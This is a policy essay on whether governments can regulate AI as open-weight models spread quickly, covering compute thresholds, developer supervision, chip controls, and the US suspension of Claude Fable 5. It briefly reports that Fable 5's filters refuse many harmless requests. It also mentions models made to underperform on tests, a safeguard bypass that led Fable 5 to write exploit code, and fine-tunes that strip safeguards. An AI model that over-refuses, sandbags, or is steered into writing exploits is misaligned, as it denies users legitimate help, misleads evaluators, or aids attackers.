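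Critics and defenders of thresholds therefore disagree less than they first appear to. Puri lists Sara Hooker, who wrote a 2024 paper on the limits of compute thresholds, among researchers who had already noticed that small models were becoming more capable. He wants regulators to consider what a model can do as well as its training compute. He recognises that tests go out of date, that a dishonest developer can make a model perform badly on purpose, and that regulators need skilled staff to keep up. Testing every small model would take far more staff than testing a few large ones, so regulators would still need a way to choose which models to test.

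### Regulating the developer or the wider system

Goemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, propose supplementing rules about individual models with other kinds of regulation, such as supervising the developer as an organisation. Regulators could require the developer to have a safety team, clear lines of responsibility and a way for staff to report concerns, or even to register or obtain permission to operate. California and New York have already taken a step in this direction by basing their heaviest duties partly on the developer's revenue.

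Supervising companies works best when there are only a few of them. Supervision could protect established developers from competition if permission is expensive to get, and companies may learn to produce the right documents without becoming safer. Goemans and colleagues accept that it does little about open-weight models or development spread across many people. For example, a group of five that fine-tunes a downloaded model may have no safety committee to inspect.

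Regulators could instead focus on the finished system. If a company builds a coding agent that is much more capable than the model inside it, that company is better placed than the model's developer to test the combination. But the few systems that matter are hard to find among a vast number of ordinary ones. In November 2025, for example, regulators would have struggled to predict that OpenClaw would deserve their attention two months later.

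Agents also create risks when they act for people and deal with one another. Goemans and colleagues suggest limiting what agents can access and giving them identification numbers that help trace who is responsible for them. These measures could work even when a small team built the agent, if the websites and services it uses check for them.

Cloud companies that rent out chips could also verify their customers' identities, watch for unusual patterns of use, and look more closely when several warning signs appear together. These checks would intrude on customers' privacy, and Goemans and colleagues are unsure whether they would be legal or affordable on the scale required. They would also miss a team that runs a small model on its own graphics card.

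Goemans and colleagues consider the objection that regulators should keep focusing on the base model's developer, since all these improvements depend on that model. They agree that the best models set the upper limit on what anyone can do. But as freely available models improve, more people can reach a dangerous level without using the best ones. They want to keep the rules for large models and add protections at other points, including some outside AI. For example, the White House's AI Action Plan calls for federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders. Screening can stop a dangerous order regardless of how much compute went into the model that helped design it.

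## Whether fast diffusion defeats deliberate regulation

Some people conclude from the speed of open-weight models that slow, careful regulation of AI can't work. Set out in steps, their argument has four premises:

1. A dangerous capability reaches small teams within months of its first appearance.
2. Governments take years to make a law and start enforcing it.
3. A law can prevent harm only if it takes effect before the capability reaches small teams.
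4. Once small teams have the capability, governments can't police them.

If all four are true, a slow law always comes too late. Some people then call for faster and harsher controls, and others for none. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council of advisers on science and technology, warned against "bureaucratic controls" when Moonshot announced Kimi K3. But Sacks was mainly worried that regulation would make the United States lose the AI race, which is a separate question from whether regulation can work.

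### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

People complained that law was too slow for technology long before language models existed. Legal scholars call this the pacing problem, which is also the subtitle of Marchant, Allenby and Herkert's (2011) essay collection *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*. In his chapter, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, the law professor Gary Marchant argues that technology is speeding up while legislatures, regulators and courts are, if anything, slowing down, which leaves some problems under outdated rules and others with no meaningful rules. The book's introduction gives the example of privacy laws, which legislators write for the technology of the time and which soon no longer fit what companies do.

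David Collingridge described a related difficulty in 1980. Early in a technology's life, society can still change its course but doesn't know enough about the harm to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling quote him on what happens later in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

Both writers saw some hope for control. Marchant wanted new legal tools. Collingridge recommended keeping several technical options open and preferring reversible decisions. Open weights help keep options open, because a user who can choose among several downloadable models doesn't depend on one company, but nobody can reverse the release of a model's weights.

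AI also makes Collingridge's problem of early ignorance less serious in one respect, because governments can test closed models to learn roughly what small teams will soon be able to download, if the developers allow it. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos months before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3.

### How long governments take

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could first fine developers of general-purpose models in August 2026, 64 months later. The Act came into force in August 2024, and legislators chose to delay these fines for another two years. The original proposal also had no rules for general-purpose models, and legislators added those rules during the negotiations.

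California was much quicker. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, and it took effect a year later. He had already spent most of 2024 on a stricter bill, which the governor vetoed. Counting from that bill's introduction, the process took almost two years.

| Event | Time taken |
|---|---|
| Open-weight models match closed models at hacking (AISI's July estimate) | 4 to 7 months |
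| Z.ai releases GLM-5.3's weights after Anthropic announces Mythos | Almost 5 months |
| EU AI Act, from proposal to possible fines on general-purpose models | 64 months |
| California's SB 53, from introduction to taking effect | 12 months |
| China restricts OpenClaw after it passes 100,000 stars | 40 days |
| The US government restricts Claude Fable 5 after its release | 3 days |

Governments can act within days or weeks when they already have the power, but new powers take years to create. China's restrictions applied to state bodies and banks, and the US government used its existing authority over exports.

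### A rule for one capability or for a class of developers

Whether a slow law comes too late depends on what it regulates. If legislators start writing a law only once a dangerous ability appears, and open-weight models acquire that ability five months later, the law will take effect seven months after the ability has spread at California's pace, and 59 months after at the EU's.

Suppose lawmakers propose a single law that covers every developer of the most advanced models, whatever those models can do. Suppose also that a new dangerous ability appears every six months for the next ten years, 20 in all, and that each spreads five months after it appears. At California's pace, 19 of the 20 abilities would spread only after the law was in force. Even at the EU's slower pace, 11 would.

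The EU's duties for the most advanced models began in August 2025, ten months before Anthropic released Fable 5. The Commission couldn't yet fine anyone when Fable 5 came out, but a law already applied, so nobody had to write a new rule about AI hacking.

A law in force may still achieve little. If it requires only a published safety plan, AI know-how spreads just as it would have without the law. Rules can also go out of date, as fixed compute thresholds may.

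A law is still useful after some small teams have acquired an AI capability, because other groups will acquire it later and those that already have it may use it for years. A rule requiring hospitals to replace insecure equipment, for example, protects patients whenever it takes effect, though it protects more of them if it takes effect early.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, while Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards and went on general sale. Three days later, the company received an export control order to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. It could not reliably check customers' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

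Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order came from the US government but does not name a department. The Commerce Department appears to have been responsible, since Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later withdrew the controls by letter, according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*.

The government acted after it learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The order didn't explain the security concern in any detail.

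Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the technique revealed no capability unique to Mythos-level models. In the company's tests, less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion.

Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique over 99% of the time. The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Fable 5 returned the next day. Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity.

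The order took effect almost immediately and won the government several commitments, but it was hardly deliberate regulation. With one letter that gave few details, the government cut off a product that Anthropic says had reached hundreds of millions of people. The company said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

The White House had already asked Anthropic that spring not to expand access to the original Mythos, although it had no legal power to insist. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* blames legislators for failing to act sooner, and quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, calling the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". Officials also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its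 most advanced models* that OpenAI complied but didn't want such requests to become the long-term default. The lack of a suitable law didn't stop the government from intervening, but it left companies with less idea of what to expect.

A similar order would do little about a model whose weights are public. As *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out, a developer can't monitor, update or withdraw a copy that someone else has downloaded.

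*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases from 2025. When outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It couldn't do that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading over 3 million times a month.

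### Companies that small teams depend on

Most small teams get their chips, weights and materials from a much smaller number of companies. Governments can regulate those companies, even though they cannot inspect every group of five people with a graphics card.

Cloud companies matter most for the largest models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 1,400 gigabytes even at 4 bits each. A team would need at least 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold them. Semafor's *Kimi K3 threatens AI business models* (2026) puts the cost of a suitable cluster in the millions, but at $2 per chip-hour, renting 18 chips costs $36 an hour. A small team would therefore probably rent, and the cloud company could check the team's identity.

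Such checks already exist in parts of the industry. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten essay *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes US rules from January 2026 for selling certain chips to China. The rules require chipmakers to verify their customers' identities and to show that those customers verify their own customers' identities. Checks on cloud customers would still miss teams that run smaller models on their own graphics cards.

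Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, and that altered image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. Model-hosting sites can remove dangerous files. Casper and colleagues think withdrawing a model can make it much harder to get, but that nobody can reliably stop people from using or sharing existing copies. Removal therefore probably works better against casual users than against a determined group, which may already have the file.

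There is less evidence about legal liability. Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, an article by Lambert, quotes an Axios report that the White House considered an executive order requiring American companies that host Chinese models to guarantee the models' security and accept liability for breaches. This would have given hosts a reason to check models and customers carefully. It wouldn't have affected a team that ran the model itself, and even if a team of five were liable, it could rarely pay for serious damage. Responsibility is also hard to assign when several developers in different countries have modified a model.

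Suppliers of dangerous materials can stop some biological attacks, because a design for a pathogen is harmless until someone makes the pathogen. But the DNA screening in the White House's AI Action Plan covers only federally funded researchers, so a privately funded team could look for a supplier that doesn't screen. Hackers don't need to buy such materials, so the nearest equivalent safeguard is to make their targets harder to break into.

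### The view that open weights are ungovernable

Lambert argues that governments can't effectively ban digital products, especially when the users are criminals. In his view, heavy regulation would delay open-weight models only slightly and would mislead people into thinking they no longer needed to prepare. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) compares weights to encryption software, which people can copy instantly, and contrasts them with the centrifuges used to enrich uranium. It argues that restricting open-weight models, on its own, moves the danger to places where governments can see and control less.

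The argument is persuasive about weights that are already public, but before release one company controls them. Moonshot announced K3 eleven days before the date it had set for publishing the weights, and Z.ai held GLM-5.3 back for two weeks. A government with authority over the developer could require tests during such a period, or a longer delay. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes allowing a model's release only if it passes specific safety tests.

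In practice, that government would often have to be China's. Alexander thinks an American ban on hosting Chinese models wouldn't be very effective, while a Chinese ban on producing them would be. But according to Interconnects, Xi Jinping committed China to open-source AI in July 2026, the same week Moonshot announced K3. So for now, the main obstacle to controlling these releases is political.

Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training text. Casper and colleagues describe a filtering method that used less than 1% of the compute needed to train the model. Filtering has greatly reduced what some models know about biological threats, though it didn't work when researchers tried it on gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues are less sure that it can help with hacking, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Someone can also undo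 any model's safeguards with enough further training.

Lambert's position is more moderate than his remark about bans suggests. He thinks it is safest for the best models to stay closed for several months before open-weight models match them. People can agree that this gap is useful while disagreeing about how to preserve it.

### Controlling chips

If weights can't be recalled, governments could try to control the hardware needed to produce them. Sastry and colleagues compare chips with the uranium used in nuclear weapons. Both are hard to produce, and large projects need a lot of them, so inspectors can count them. But chips have many more harmless uses than enriched uranium, and better methods keep reducing the number of chips a project needs.

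Alexander's essay defends Plan A, a proposal for the United States and China to regulate AI together. The plan comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Chip factories, buyers and data centres would register with their governments and accept inspections. Data centres that train models would publish basic facts about their training runs. Either country would eventually be able to halt the chips remotely.

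Critics have called the plan a surveillance state. Alexander replies that it resembles American rules for addictive medicines, which create a lot of paperwork but leave most people alone. The plan would also barely affect ordinary computers. It estimates that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world, and the largest successful training run spread across different locations has reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale.

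Plan A would also ban the training of new open-weight models after 2030, which Alexander admits is a real loss of freedom. In return, companies would have to publish their research so that others with enough chips could build comparable models. He worries that a less idealistic government would adopt the ban and drop the duty to publish.

Like the existing limits on chips, Plan A would do little about models that people have already downloaded. Alexander doesn't expect the plan to pass soon, and in the plan's scenario it stays outside mainstream politics until 2028 or 2029. By then, if recent lags continue, small teams will probably have open-weight models much more capable than today's closed ones.

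### Using the preparation window

Helen Toner argued in 2025 that governments should concentrate on adapting to new AI abilities before they spread, rather than rely on preventing their spread. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, by Bernardi and colleagues (2024), describes how society can adapt by making harmful uses less likely, defending against them, or repairing the damage afterwards.

This view depends on governments supervising large developers, because those developers are usually the first to see a new ability. Heim and Pilz want them to warn governments early and to use their best models to build defensive tools. Project Glasswing did something similar as a private initiative. Governments could require such warnings by law without trying to control every small team that gets the ability later.

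The main difficulty is that the window may be too short. Five months apparently wasn't enough even for the Glasswing firms to clear their backlog of flaws, and most organisations have far less money and skill.

Heim and Pilz also warn that in some fields, such as biotechnology, attackers may have a large advantage even if defenders have better models. They think governments should then consider delaying the spread of AI capabilities, for instance by limiting access to computing power. Adaptation and restriction can therefore support each other, since a delay is most useful if defenders use it to prepare.

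### Regulating use instead of models

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, also favour resilience but are more sceptical of restricting access to models. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that attempts to stop AI from spreading are hard to enforce and make society depend on a few points of failure. They think governments should mostly regulate what people do with AI and strengthen the systems that people might use it to attack.

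The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the greatest current danger from open models is that governments will restrict them and harm innovation and liberty. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) adds that the government's complaints after K3's release were about fraudulent access to American models and smuggled chips. Governments can act against both without restricting open weights.

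This approach fits ordinary crimes well. A fraudster who uses a downloaded model to write emails still commits fraud, and investigators can trace the payments as they did before. It fits less well when the attacker is abroad or the damage is too great to undo, because the threat of later punishment gives little protection.

Resilience needs legislation too. A water company may not pay to replace old equipment if its customers would bear most of the cost of an attack, so a government might have to require or fund the work. Such a law could take as long to pass as a law regulating AI models, but its effect wouldn't depend on which model the attackers used or where they got it.

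### Preparing powers in advance

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) proposes that governments prepare to regulate without imposing heavy rules yet. Governments would hire experts, set up secure ways to test models and share information, and give regulators flexible legal powers to use if a serious danger appears. All this takes years, so Winter and Bullock think a government that waits until the danger is obvious will probably miss its chance to respond sensibly.

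They are wary of detailed rules written too early. Their example is the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, an American law on home taping that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. They think the government's hands-off approach to the early internet has held up better.

Their proposal is "radical" mainly in how much they would spend. Because they think AI could change society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, they argue that a measure would be worth funding even if it had a 95% chance of achieving nothing. They are much more careful about harming innovation, and say their policies would impose only negligible burdens on companies.

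The times in the table support their main point, since governments acted quickly with powers they already had. But the Fable 5 order also shows what can go wrong with such powers. Export control law was flexible enough for officials to stop a model within three days of its release, but it also let them do so without telling the company why. A better law would specify in advance what evidence justifies an order, who reviews it and when it expires.

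A regulator that waits for clear proof of danger may also lose its best options. It can suspend a closed model at any time, as Washington did, but it can delay an open-weight model only before the developer publishes the weights. Powers over open-weight models would therefore have to apply before release, when the evidence is weaker, so regulators would sometimes delay models that turned out to be safe.

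### What restriction costs

Stricter control of open weights would leave more people dependent on a few companies. In July 2026 an open letter organised by Microsoft warned that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a small number of them makes this worse. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 companies among the letter's signatories, including Nvidia and Amazon. Many of them sell chips or cloud services to people who run open-weight models, so they also have a commercial interest in open weights.

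Still, the Fable 5 suspension had just illustrated the signatories' point. One order to one company stopped customers worldwide from using the model, whereas a business running its own copy of an open-weight model could have kept using it. Anthropic didn't sign the letter. It replied that it had never called for a ban on open-weight models, but repeated its concerns about cyberattacks, biological attacks and authoritarian governments.

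Restrictions can also take useful tools away from defenders. Lambert points out that if the United States banned Chinese open-weight models, attackers abroad could still use them to look for weaknesses in American systems. American defenders would have to rely on closed models whose safeguards block some security work. Anthropic admits that Fable 5's filters deliberately refuse many harmless requests, and that the filter it added to satisfy the government flags ordinary programming work more often. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 during the July attack is the best-known example of what defenders could lose. (Cato cites the same incident but wrongly names Claude, not OpenAI's models, as the attacker.)

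Open weights may slow frontier AI development. Ball, who now works at OpenAI, argues that they discourage investment in frontier models, and Lambert agrees that cheap competition leaves the leading labs with less profit to reinvest. If they are right, a ban on open weights could speed up the development of the most advanced models while slowing their spread. Lambert doubts the effect is strong enough to stop OpenAI and Anthropic from remaining among the world's most valuable companies.

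The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests weighing these drawbacks by asking how much a release adds to the risk from models and other technologies that people already have. If Anthropic's results are right, the reported flaw in Fable 5's safeguards added little risk, because people could already get the same help from Kimi K2.7. A model that gave small teams a new ability to attack hospitals would be a much better candidate for delay.

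Regulators would also have to track cumulative risk. If each of ten successive releases raised the risk by only 5%, each might seem acceptable, but together they would raise it by 63%. Regulators could catch this by comparing each new model with those available at a fixed earlier date, as well as with the latest model available. They would then need to decide how much total risk to accept, which they could do before the next model arrived.
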